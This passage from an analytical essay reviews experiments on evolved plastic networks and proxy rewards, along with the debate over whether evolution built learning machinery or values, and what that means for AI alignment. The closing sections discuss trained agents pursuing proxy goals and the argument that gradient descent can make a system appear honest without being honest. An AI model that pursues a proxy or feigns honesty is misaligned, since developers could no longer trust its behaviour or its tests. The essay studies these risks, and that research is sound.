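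In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent kept learning from its true reward, with no separate test phase. It earned points by cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it was so clumsy that cutting more trees was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time. Continued learning then corrected this, and the agent left enough trees standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover.

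Shah and colleagues also limit goal misgeneralization to cases where the agent retains the abilities it needs for the intended task, which rules out failures caused by a lack of skill. This condition is useful for robots with damaged bodies, because an injury can reduce what even a perfect controller could achieve.

### What the scores of plastic agents can show

Most tests of plastic networks in new conditions recorded only how well the agent did on the outer objective. The table groups the main tests by what conclusions their measurements can support.

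| Experiment | New condition | Measurement | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floreano and Urzelai, light-switching robot | Different walls, robots and layouts | Score, with descriptions of the movements | Plastic robots still do the task; fixed-weight robots mostly lose competence |
| Najarro and Risi, walking robot | Unfamiliar leg damage | Distance | Score falls from 1,051 to 452; reason unclear |
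| Palm and colleagues, walking robot | Longer front legs | Distance | Score is 928 on the standard body and 364 on the new one; reason unclear |
| Wang and colleagues, maze agent | Larger mazes | Score | Still reaches goals; score falls, partly because routes are longer |
| Tonelli and Mouret, Skinner box | New pairs of lights and levers | Number of sets learned | Some networks still score well; others fail to learn |
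| Levine and colleagues, ranking network | Linked and longer rankings | Share of correct answers | Still scores well, then loses competence on some pairs at 20 items |

The fall from 1,051 to 452 doesn't show whether the walking robot's goal changed. The robot could have walked slowly in the right direction, stumbled, or moved quickly along a curved path that earned little reward. It walked almost as far with the mirror image of this injury as it did intact, so the physical limits of the injured body can't explain most of the loss. Distinguishing the remaining possibilities would require a second measurement, such as speed in any direction.

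Tasks with only two answers are easier to interpret. The ranking networks fell to chance on some pairs, which suggests they had lost track of the order. A network that competently pursued the opposite goal, such as choosing the lower-ranked item, would have been wrong much more than half the time.

The simulated bees continued to succeed at the outer objective when the flower colors swapped roles, because they relearned which flowers to visit. Their nectar sensor measured exactly what selection rewarded, so the swap did not separate a proxy from the objective.

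### Agents with no evaluation signal

The word "pursues" means little for an agent like Najarro and Risi's walking robot, which has nothing inside it that marks outcomes as good or bad. Shah and colleagues define an agent as having a goal in a given setting if it does the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. By that definition, the intact robot has many goals at once, including covering distance, keeping its body off the ground and moving its legs rhythmically. An injury might spoil its walking but leave the rhythm intact. Saying that it then pursued rhythm instead of distance would only redescribe its movements.

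The word is more useful for the redness-driven animal than for the walking robot because it lets us predict what the animal will learn. If a new scent leads to red objects, the animal will come to follow that scent. The robot has no signal like redness on which we could base such a prediction.

An evolved rule might still regulate some internal quantity. In an earlier invented example, a rule kept returning a motor neuron's activity to 0.6. A robot with this rule pursues that activity level roughly as a thermostat pursues a temperature, but its target is the neuron's activity, not the distance walked. A lower walking score would not reveal such a target. To find one in a real evolved network, researchers would have to identify the regulated quantity, disturb it, and check whether the network restored it.

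### A population that gave up collecting coins

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* provides the closest evidence about what happens when a reward stops matching the conditions for survival. It simulates an ecosystem of agents that eat plants, reproduce and die, and that learn from a reward with seven components. Three components reward eating, having offspring and picking up coins, one penalizes pain, and the other three reward gains in goods or skills that agents can exchange.

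The coins are deliberately useless, and collecting them takes time and energy that an agent could use for food or mating, but at the start each coin earns a reward of 0.3. The population survived with up to 30 new coins every ten seconds but always died out with 50 or more. In the main experiment, this rate started at 10 and rose steadily to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 simulated seconds.

| What could change during the experiment | Populations surviving the slower rise | Populations surviving the faster rise |
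| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or only bodily traits | 0% | 0% |
| Behavior, with or without bodily traits | 0% | 0% |
| Behavior and rewards | 80% | 83% |
| Behavior, rewards and bodily traits | 75% | 0% |

When the rewards were fixed, the agents kept gathering almost every available coin until the population collapsed. Learning delayed the collapse but never prevented it. The study's separate records of coin collection and population size show that the agents had not simply lost their skills. But successful reward-seeking does not fully explain the collapse, because dying early carried a penalty of 1. According to the study, agents could have earned more from the same rewards by collecting fewer coins and living longer. They did not learn this before the population died out.

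In the successful populations, the reward for a coin fell to about 0.03, while the rewards for eating and reproducing stayed near their starting values. The change happened between generations, as each mother passed on an adjusted copy of her own reward values. The adjustment depended on how much she had earned from each component compared with an expected amount for her age, which she had inherited. If she had earned more than expected from coins, her offspring received a slightly higher coin reward than hers, and if she had earned less, a slightly lower one.

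This adjustment cannot detect that coins are harmful, and a mother who collects unusually many coins gives her offspring a stronger taste for them. Reproduction corrects this, because agents that spend more time on coins tend to have fewer offspring. Over many births, the offspring of agents that ignored coins came to dominate.

When coins became poisonous, draining energy and making reproduction less likely, the coin reward fell to about 0.01, and 75% of populations survived if the poison increased more slowly. None survived when the poison was stronger and increased faster. In another experiment, agents with almost no coin reward encountered coins for the first time. The reward stayed near zero if the coins were useless, but rose to its maximum of 1 if they provided energy and helped agents reproduce.

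Allowing bodies to evolve sometimes led to a different solution. Under the slower rise, the agents became smaller and shorter-lived, and the population grew very large. By the end, it could survive while collecting nearly all the coins, even though each carried little reward. Under the faster rise, the population died out before such bodies became common.

Richard Bailey, who ran the study, designed most of this mechanism by hand. He wrote the adjustment rule, chose the seven components, and set their starting values by trial and error. He also fixed the penalty for pain as a reference for the other rewards. The simulation could change only the sizes of the other six rewards, so it could not add a component that Bailey had left out. The agents learned by PPO and shared one network, instead of each having its own plastic connections. The study shows that a population under selection can correct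 a bad reward, but that reward came from the experimenter, not from an outer optimizer that had found a proxy.

### Proxies that evolved without being chosen

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), each simulated prey animal inherits four numbers that determine how rewarding it finds eating, moving, being near other prey and being near a predator. It starts life with a random network and learns from these rewards by PPO. The four numbers evolved from close to zero through mutation, and selection depended only on survival and reproduction.

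Prey often evolved a negative reward for being near predators, which Kanagawa and Doya compare to fear. But in two of the five main runs, most prey found predators rewarding. These prey also found one another strongly rewarding, and the researchers suggest that grouping made individual fear less necessary. Within one run, two family lines coexisted for a long time, one staying in larger groups and the other turning away from predators more sharply. A reward that looks harmful by itself can therefore persist if the animal's other rewards compensate for it. Such prey might approach predators and die if they had to live alone, but comparing populations that evolved with different predators does not test this.

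Evolved rewards can also become outdated because other agents change. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly aligning an agent's rewards with its fitness. When many agents learn and evolve together, each one's behavior affects the others' fitness, so the best rewards keep changing.

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that took agents with an evolved plasticity rule, separated a proxy from the outer objective, and measured which of the two the agents pursued. The closest experiment is in *Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024), where evolution removed the reward from the learning process. An agent has ten steps to reach a target, then receives a reward based on how close it got. Its view of the target is rotated by a different angle in each life, so it has to learn how its movements relate to what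 it sees.

The agents began with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, which took more than 3,000 attempts to learn the task. Evolution could add connections that changed other connections during an agent's lifetime, using any information in the network. The evolved agents learned 300 times faster and no longer used the reward. They didn't need it, because an agent can tell how its view is rotated from how the target appears to move after each step, such as shifting left when the agent moves north.

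Such a learning rule resembles the one driven by redness, but during evolution it had a fitness advantage rather than equal fitness. The reward arrived once per attempt, while the target's position was available at every step. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to favor proxies that provide more frequent information than the objective. Arnold and colleagues' agents learn to approach the target because approaching it was always right while they evolved. If the target became harmful, they would presumably still learn to reach it just as quickly, since a lower reward would no longer affect their learning.

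## The claim that evolution built learning machinery rather than values

Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves. Evolution's outer objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies an individual passes on through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. But few people try to spread their genes as widely as they can. People eat sweets, fall in love, make art and use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that if selection for fitness produced minds that don't seek fitness, then training an AI system on some objective may produce a system that doesn't seek that objective.

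Recent works repeat the argument with much the same examples. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson reads Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as arguing that knowing how a mind came about helps little in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would like ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* applies the argument to AI. Developers can't directly give a system a wish to help people, so they reward outward signs of it, such as people's approval. The system may end up with an internal preference that, once it has more power, it can best satisfy in a way as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. *Deep Learning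 for Physicists* (2026) uses contraception and sweet food to make the related point that a trained model's own goal has to match its training objective only on the training data.

The argument has a cautious form and a bold one. The cautious form is that an outer optimizer can produce an agent whose goals differ from the outer objective, and the example of humans is enough to show this. The bold form is that the human case shows a large divergence is the normal result, which holds only if AI training resembles evolution in whatever respect caused the divergence. The claim that evolution built learning machinery rather than values is an argument against that resemblance.

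### Why genes may be unable to point to a concept

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner begins with a problem facing developers who want an AI system to value trees. During training, the system will probably form an internal representation of a tree, but the developers can't know in advance where in the system it will form. They therefore can't write code before training that finds the representation and uses it to make the system value trees.

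Turner argues that the same problem arises with genes and the brain. A child has to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to represent death probably won't be in a predictable place. Genes therefore can't specify where to connect a circuit that would detect thoughts of death and respond with fear. The same applies to thoughts about seeking power or cheating on a partner. Signals from the senses are easier to use, since the nerve cells that carry them are in predictable places. Genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to the output of the retina and have it trigger a reward. Turner concludes that genes specify fairly simple machinery, mainly learning systems and reward circuits, and that people's values develop as this machinery interacts with the world.

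Genes could get around the problem of locating learned concepts if each concept formed in the same relative place in every brain. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas but still care about others. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, so it can't explain why they care. He put the chance that evolution had found a workaround at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022.

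Commenters on the essay suggested two indirect routes. One is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick starts with a crude inborn detector for large moving things nearby. These are nearly always its parents, and the detector guides the learning of a more precise representation, which then takes over. The detector is crude enough that a chick that sees a human or a glider at the critical time may follow that instead. The other route uses signals from inside the body. Animals regulated hunger and responded to danger long before they had large learning brains, and newer brain areas may learn to predict these older signals. A thought about an armed stranger could then set off the old fear response through a learned association.

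Turner replied that imprinting depends on things the chick can sense directly, so it doesn't show genes locating a learned concept. He also asked for evidence that body signals give genes access to abstract concepts. He may be right on both points, but the indirect routes still weaken his conclusion. Evolution can work through an inborn signal that reliably accompanies a parent or an enemy while the brain is learning about them, without having to find the neurons that represent either. That could give it considerable influence over what people care about, at least in surroundings where the signal is reliable.

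### Which process AI training resembles

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope uses this picture of the brain to object to the evolution argument. He argues that once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, we can learn nothing more about their values from natural selection. He therefore thinks the useful comparison for AI training is with how people's values develop from the rewards they receive during life. Gradient descent changes an AI system's weights directly, much as learning changes the connections in a brain, whereas natural selection changes only genes.

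Pope adds that billions of people provide separate examples of human learning, while our species evolved only once. Researchers can also study learning as it happens, but they have to guess at ancient selection pressures. In predicting how an AI system's values will relate to its training objective, he gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution, and 36% to other sources such as economics and machine-learning experiments. He later moved much of the weight to the machine-learning experiments.

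Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people value fitness itself. Selection acts only on differences between individuals, and none of our distant ancestors had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could value it more than others did. Fitness would also make a poor reward for learning, because an action may come decades before the grandchildren it leads to. According to Pope, evolution used reward shaping, or rewarding earlier steps toward a distant goal. Sex, for example, is rewarding long before any child is born. Developers have more freedom because they can reward an AI system for anything they can measure. A language model also learns about human values from its training text.

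Pope extended the argument in 2023 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that keep it aligned. Pope argues that a person born today is a new training run, with roughly the same learning machinery as our ancestors but different data. People who cite evolution often treat the ancestral world as the training environment and the modern world as the place where the trained system is used. Pope objects that a person born today learned nothing in the ancestral world.

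Two agents described earlier show the difference. Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent with the coin at the end of the level. It learned to reach the end, and the same trained network then ignored a coin placed elsewhere. The hypothetical animal that learns from redness is born after its food has turned blue, and it learns from scratch to seek worthless red objects. Pope argues that people with contraceptives resemble the animal, whereas the worry about AI concerns cases like the video-game agent.

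But this example also exposes a weakness in the objection, because the video-game agent pursued the wrong goal without any second level of learning. A critic of Pope argued more generally that if many proxies fit the training data and fail elsewhere, any optimizer is likely to pick one of them unless something biases it toward the intended goal. On this view, a divergence can arise with one level of learning as well as with two.

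Pope expects that most people would refuse to press a button that would stimulate their reward circuits as strongly as possible but also kill a family member. They act on values that earlier rewards helped to form, even where those values now earn them less reward. Human learning, his preferred comparison, therefore has its own divergence between values and rewards. This divergence looks milder, since a person who grew up loving dogs rarely ends up wanting a world without them.

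### Three versions of the claim

"Evolution built learning machinery rather than values" can mean several things, depending on how much the genes specify.

In the *learner-only* version, genes specify a learning process, and everything a person cares about comes from experience. Najarro and Risi's walking robot is an example. Almost no one defends this version as an account of people. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, notes that even the most radical behaviorists accepted a few inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar.

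In the *learner-plus-rewards* version, genes also specify what feels good or bad, and people learn their particular values from that. Turner, Pope and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes hold this version. In reply to CuriousApe11's 2023 question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, including its reward function.

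In the *inborn-values* version, genes specify a large part of what people want, and experience fills in the details. Byrnes associates the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby with a school that gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school than to himself. Miller also belongs here, since he describes the mind as a rich set of evolved adaptations, each suited to a particular problem such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats.

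| Author | What the genes specify | Closest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turner | Learning systems and simple rewards tied to the senses | Learner plus rewards |
| Pope | The learning process and reward circuitry | Learner plus rewards |
| Byrnes | A learning algorithm, the brain's large-scale wiring and an intricate reward function that changes with age | Learner plus rewards |
| Miller | Many specialized preferences and emotions | Inborn values |
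| Yudkowsky and Soares | Genes that bias how brain circuits form, with real friendship as one result | Nearer to inborn values |

Part of the disagreement is about words. Byrnes says Turner and Pope use "values" for what he would call desires, such as liking a certain brand of chocolate, a river or a neighbor. An adult may have thousands of these, and nobody thinks each has its own gene. He guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the inborn reward function, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. Evolution did not specify all these desires, but if a liking for sweetness or company counts as a value, it did give people values by building their rewards.

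Learning machinery and values are hard to separate in the simulated bees of Niv and colleagues. The sign of a coefficient in the bees' learning rule determines whether they come to seek nectar or avoid it. Because that coefficient is both part of the learning machinery and the source of the bees' preference, it would be misleading to say that they inherit machinery rather than values.

### Heritable values

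Miller's main objection comes from behavior genetics. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49%. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Miller reports heritabilities of about 40% for political values and cites evidence that moral and religious values are also heritable. He argues that this fits badly with a theory in which everyone inherits the same few crude rewards and learns the rest.

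Byrnes accepts the twin studies and explains their results through rewards. If people inherit slightly different reward functions, they will tend to settle into different ways of living. The invented animals that learned about red and blue lights are an extreme example, since those that inherited g = +1 learned to seek sugar and those that inherited g = −1 learned to avoid it. Suppose half the population has each value, and the surroundings each animal is assigned to do not depend on g.

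| Animals for which the red light leads to sugar | How often g = +1 means approaching red | Heritability of the response to red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 1 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 0.64 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |

In the top row, genes explain all the variation in how the animals respond to red, although no gene refers to red. In the bottom row, the animals inherit the same things, but g alone doesn't predict their response. High heritability therefore doesn't show that genes encode the value itself, and low heritability doesn't show that genes are irrelevant.

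Miller also points out that the heritability of many traits rises as people grow up, with that of intelligence going from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thinks that if genes set up a few rewards before birth, heritability should fall with age. Byrnes thinks it should rise. For example, someone whose inherited rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them as a sheltered child who has never heard them, but may do so after meeting more people and reading more widely. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward would make those ideas appealing, which leaves a gap in the explanation.

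He also rejects the assumption that genetic influence ends at birth. Sex drive rises at puberty through physical development, not learning. Inborn rewards can therefore change on a schedule, which complicates Pope's account too. An AI system whose reward changed halfway through training could keep some preferences from the earlier stage, as Brown and Young's agents did when their target changed.

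Miller's more basic objection to Turner's reasoning is that genes build a spine without scanning a finished one to locate its parts, so they should be able to build a preference the same way. Pope replied that the hard part is connecting a fixed circuit to something the brain learns. A spine develops in much the same form in everyone, but a concept may not. He also said that he would expect genes to explain about half the variation in people's values, and that his theory is more about how genes have their effect than how large it is. Heritability is evidence against the idea that everyone inherits identical rewards, but it can't show whether genes supply a learner plus rewards or the values themselves.

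### Proxies that worked for a while

Another dispute concerns how badly evolution failed. Some commenters on Pope's essay described evolution's target as whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, including cooperation, sex, a fear of death and a taste for sugar and fat. By that standard, people still want much of what evolution built them to want. Fitness itself is hard to teach because feedback about it is rare and often comes after death, while food, friendship and sex give frequent feedback during life. These commenters argued that if evolution gave people values that are easy to learn, developers should find it fairly easy to teach the same values to an AI system.

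Others replied that this makes evolution look successful only by lowering the standard for success. They argued that evolution produced workable proxies for fitness because better ones were too hard to produce, and that even these stopped tracking fitness once people had birth control, pornography and processed food. The proxies were also tested over billions of lives, and no single failure was likely to end the process. One critic added that some people care about things that give them no frequent feedback, such as how many people will live in the distant future. The response was that thousands of years of culture had taught people to think that way. If so, human values depend on a cultural process that neither genes nor one person's rewards can explain.

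In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares considers a milder defense of evolution, that it may have come close because people care about children and many badly want to have some. He replies that two goals can recommend similar actions in ordinary conditions but very different ones when someone pursues either to an extreme. For example, the sweetest wild fruits may also be among the most nourishing, but the sweetest substances a chemist can make provide almost no nourishment. A small difference between an agent's goal and the intended one can matter more when the agent has more options.

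An exchange about smallpox shows how hard it is to judge the size of the divergence. For most of history nobody could wipe out a disease, and then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people eradicated smallpox. A defender of the evolution argument cited this as evidence that old, general drives such as curiosity and the fear of death can suddenly produce new behavior. A critic replied that the values behind the behavior were familiar, since people in the distant past would have understood the motive and might have celebrated the doctors. The bold form of the argument needs a case in which the values themselves would seem alien to such people. Contraception is a doubtful example, because people use it while pursuing old desires for sex and companionship.

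### How much wiring genes can specify

A different challenge comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argued in 2019 that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning during life. Animals are born with highly structured brains that let them act soon after birth and learn quickly. Genomes are too small to list every connection in the brain, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck, so they must contain compressed rules for wiring it.

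*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that the human genome can hold about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so even a genome that encoded nothing but synapses would have about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Pope has used this limit to argue that the brain must learn most of its content from scratch.

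The conclusion goes further than the arithmetic supports. A short computer program can produce a very large pattern, as long as the pattern is regular. The HyperNEAT-style encoding that Tonelli and Mouret tested generates a network's connections this way. The genome's size therefore limits how much independent detail it can specify, but not how many connections it can influence. In fruit flies, much of the brain's wiring is the same across individuals, and gene activity controls a good deal of it. Cosmides and Tooby also point out that genes can leave out anything a child is certain to meet, such as gravity or solid objects, because experience will supply it.

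Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks that genes set the large-scale wiring of the cortex, so each region tends to learn a particular kind of pattern, but that the fine connections start out more or less random. The concept of death, for example, might form in the same small area in most people but use different neurons in each. Random fine wiring is a serious obstacle if a reward circuit has to find particular neurons, but if a rough region is enough, inborn wiring may provide the predictable location that Turner says is missing.

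### Testing the premises on plastic networks

Evolved plastic networks can't settle what human genes do, but they can test some of the inferences made in the debate. Even if the outer optimizer sets only the learning rule, that rule can have specific behavior built into it, so the agent need not get that behavior from experience. A separate rule for each connection can store a fixed weight, and Chalmers found that a single rule shared by all connections could encode the answer to one task. We therefore learn little from calling something learning machinery until we know how many different situations it works in.

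Another premise is that outer optimizers can shape what an agent seeks by shaping its evaluation signal. There is good evidence for this, since nectar-seeking evolved in simulated bees and rewards evolved in simulated prey. These cases support the view that selection can produce a learner equipped with rewards, but they don't show that it produces nothing else. Agents in one of Ackley and Littman's populations inherited a ready-made habit of avoiding carnivores as well as a way of judging situations.

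Turner's claim about locating concepts gets some indirect support. In the ranking networks of Levine and colleagues, an inherited control network sets the learning signal based on the activity of the main network's last hidden layer, so an inherited circuit does respond to something inside a network that learns. But the main network has the same fixed weights in every life, which presumably keeps the meaning of that activity stable enough to use. An inherited circuit in Najarro and Risi's walking robot would lack that stability at birth, because all the robot's weights start out random. The comparison fits Turner's condition that genes need a predictable place to connect to, and it suggests that inborn wiring could provide one.

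In a 2026 eLife study, Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez tested what evolution can encode in an agent's starting weights. Their outer optimizer gives each network its starting weights, trains it briefly by gradient descent and then scores it. The best networks become parents. Their offspring inherit the weights their parents had before training, with random changes, so nothing a network learns passes to the next generation. Selection therefore favors starting weights that let a network learn well, whether or not it performs well before training.

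One task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps. Ordinary training and ordinary evolution of fixed weights both reached 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the new method, networks tested without training kept the pole up for 5.3 steps on average, no better than the 6.9 steps of untrained random networks. But when the researchers presented many possible positions of the cart and pole, these networks output the same direction as the successful ones more often than chance would predict.

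The increase in learning speed came from a different task, in which networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' error before training stayed flat or got worse. But an unevolved network needed an average of 1,597 rounds of training to master the facts, and one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Standard networks learn to tell plants from animals before they learn to tell birds from fish, but in networks from late in evolution these stages were no longer distinct.

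This result suggests that a newborn who shows no sign of an ability or preference may still have inherited a great deal that makes it easy to acquire. The study doesn't show that evolution produced better learning in general. Every generation faced the same task, so the starting weights could have been specific to its solution. The networks were also learning facts and movements, from feedback that the researchers chose.

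The philosopher Daniel Grimmer argues that simulations of this kind favor neither side in the old dispute between nativists, who emphasize inborn knowledge, and empiricists, who emphasize learning. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, imagines birds that must learn to recognize predators. Each mistake carries a probability ε of death, and the birds that survive N encounters reproduce. If f_n is the chance of a mistake at encounter n, the logarithm of a bird's fitness is

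log F = Σ log(1 − ε·f_n)

The sum covers the bird's whole youth, so early mistakes count as well as late ones. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two birds end up equally skilled, but one makes three mistakes while learning and the other makes ten. The first has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of surviving, and the second has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance. Selection can reduce the number of mistakes by changing the brain a bird is born with or by changing how that brain learns. Grimmer shows that the gradient of log F splits into one term for each. Which term matters more depends on the environment, so the balance between inborn knowledge and learning is a result of the simulation rather than an assumption.

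If predators differ in every generation, for instance, birds might inherit the ability to detect edges and tell sky from water, and learn to recognize the predators. A general learning method would be useful only where birds face many kinds of problem. This agrees with Chalmers's finding that a rule had to evolve on several tasks to work well on new ones. Selection builds learners where conditions vary but can build fixed responses where they don't, so "evolution builds learners" can't be a general law.

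Grimmer's framework is less neutral about values than about knowledge. In the bird example, each bird finds out the right answer after an attack and learns from it, so it doesn't have to inherit a signal that tells good outcomes from bad ones. To cover values, the framework would have to let that evaluation signal evolve too, with its own term in the gradient.

### Where the simulations differ from human evolution

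The most obvious difference between the simulations and human evolution is how much information is inherited. Najarro and Risi's outer optimizer sets five numbers for every connection, while human genes have one bit for thousands of synapses. Even the compact rules of Wang and colleagues use about one number for every six connections. It is therefore much easier to store particular behavior in a simulated learning rule than in genes. Finding that a simulated rule encodes weights is weak evidence that human genes do something similar on a large scale.

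Most of the simulations also use a fixed formula for fitness. Natural selection has no such formula, and the traits it favors can reverse. For example, selection sometimes favors bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote, and sometimes favors those that save the energy. Critics of the evolution argument use this to question whether humans ever had a single objective to diverge from. Defenders reply that each of those bacteria was still under selection to leave descendants, just as a Go program's objective is to win whatever tactics its opponent uses. The two simulations in which rewards evolved through survival and reproduction alone are closer to natural selection. In the rest, a stable score gives the outer optimizer a better chance than natural selection has of building agents that serve that score.

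Simulated lives are short as well. The walking robot lives for 1,000 timesteps, whereas Pope roughly estimates that a human brain updates 1.2 billion times in a generation. A short life gives an agent little time to form preferences beyond those its inherited rule more or less dictates. Such a life also lacks culture, through which people acquire many of their values from others.

The simulated agents also have no concepts like death, justice or descendants that they could come to value. The bee senses nectar and the maze agent senses its reward, each through a fixed input. Turner's problem hardly arises for them, because the outer optimizer has no learned concept to locate. Experiments with plastic networks therefore show how selection can tie learning to a sensor, but not how it could tie learning to a concept the network has acquired.

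### What follows for AI systems

If the learner-plus-rewards version is right, people's indifference to fitness is poor evidence about how far an AI system will depart from its training objective. Natural selection acted on genes, the genes shaped rewards, and the rewards shaped values through experiences that selection did not control. Standard AI training is a shorter process, in which gradient descent acts on the weights that produce the behavior.

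Even if evolution built learning machinery rather than values, it would not follow that a directly trained system will adopt its training objective. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents' weights directly, and the agents still learned proxies. The cautious form of the evolution argument therefore still holds, but it no longer needs evolution, because experiments on trained networks are better evidence for it. The learner-plus-rewards version weakens the bold form, which relies on one unusual case to estimate how often and how badly training goes wrong.

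Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the processes differ but draw the opposite conclusion from Pope. They argue in their supplement that a small genome forced natural selection to find simple solutions. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the genome had no room for a complete guide to deception, so a simple solution was genes that build people who really are good friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate patterns, so it can more easily make a system look honest without making it honest. On this account, direct control over the weights makes humanlike values less likely.

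Experiments with plastic networks offer only limited support for this claim. Compact plasticity rules did transfer better to unfamiliar mazes than rules with a separate set of numbers for each connection, which suggests that a bottleneck can change what an optimizer finds. But navigating a larger maze is very different from being honest, and a simple solution does not necessarily produce kindness. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* itself notes that most evolved species did not turn out like humans. Lions also have small genomes, yet they routinely kill other lions' cubs.

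*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to the book, compares AI training with breeding animals for particular traits. The analogy reflects an important difference from evolution that Pope also stresses: developers can test a system during training, change its data and correct it, whereas evolution never intervenes when a person starts to learn something that reduces fitness. The comparison is encouraging only for faults that developers can detect. A breeder who selects for calm behavior in the yard learns nothing about how the animal behaves elsewhere, and developers likewise can't use their tests to distinguish their objective from a proxy that matches it in every case they test.

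The human case becomes more relevant when an AI system keeps learning after its developers finish training it. Developers then control a learning process but control its results only indirectly, which is closer to the position of natural selection. The fast weights in some language models are a limited case because they last only for the current sequence. If a system kept such changes for months and learned from them what to pursue, its developers would have much less direct control over its values than they have over the weights they train today.
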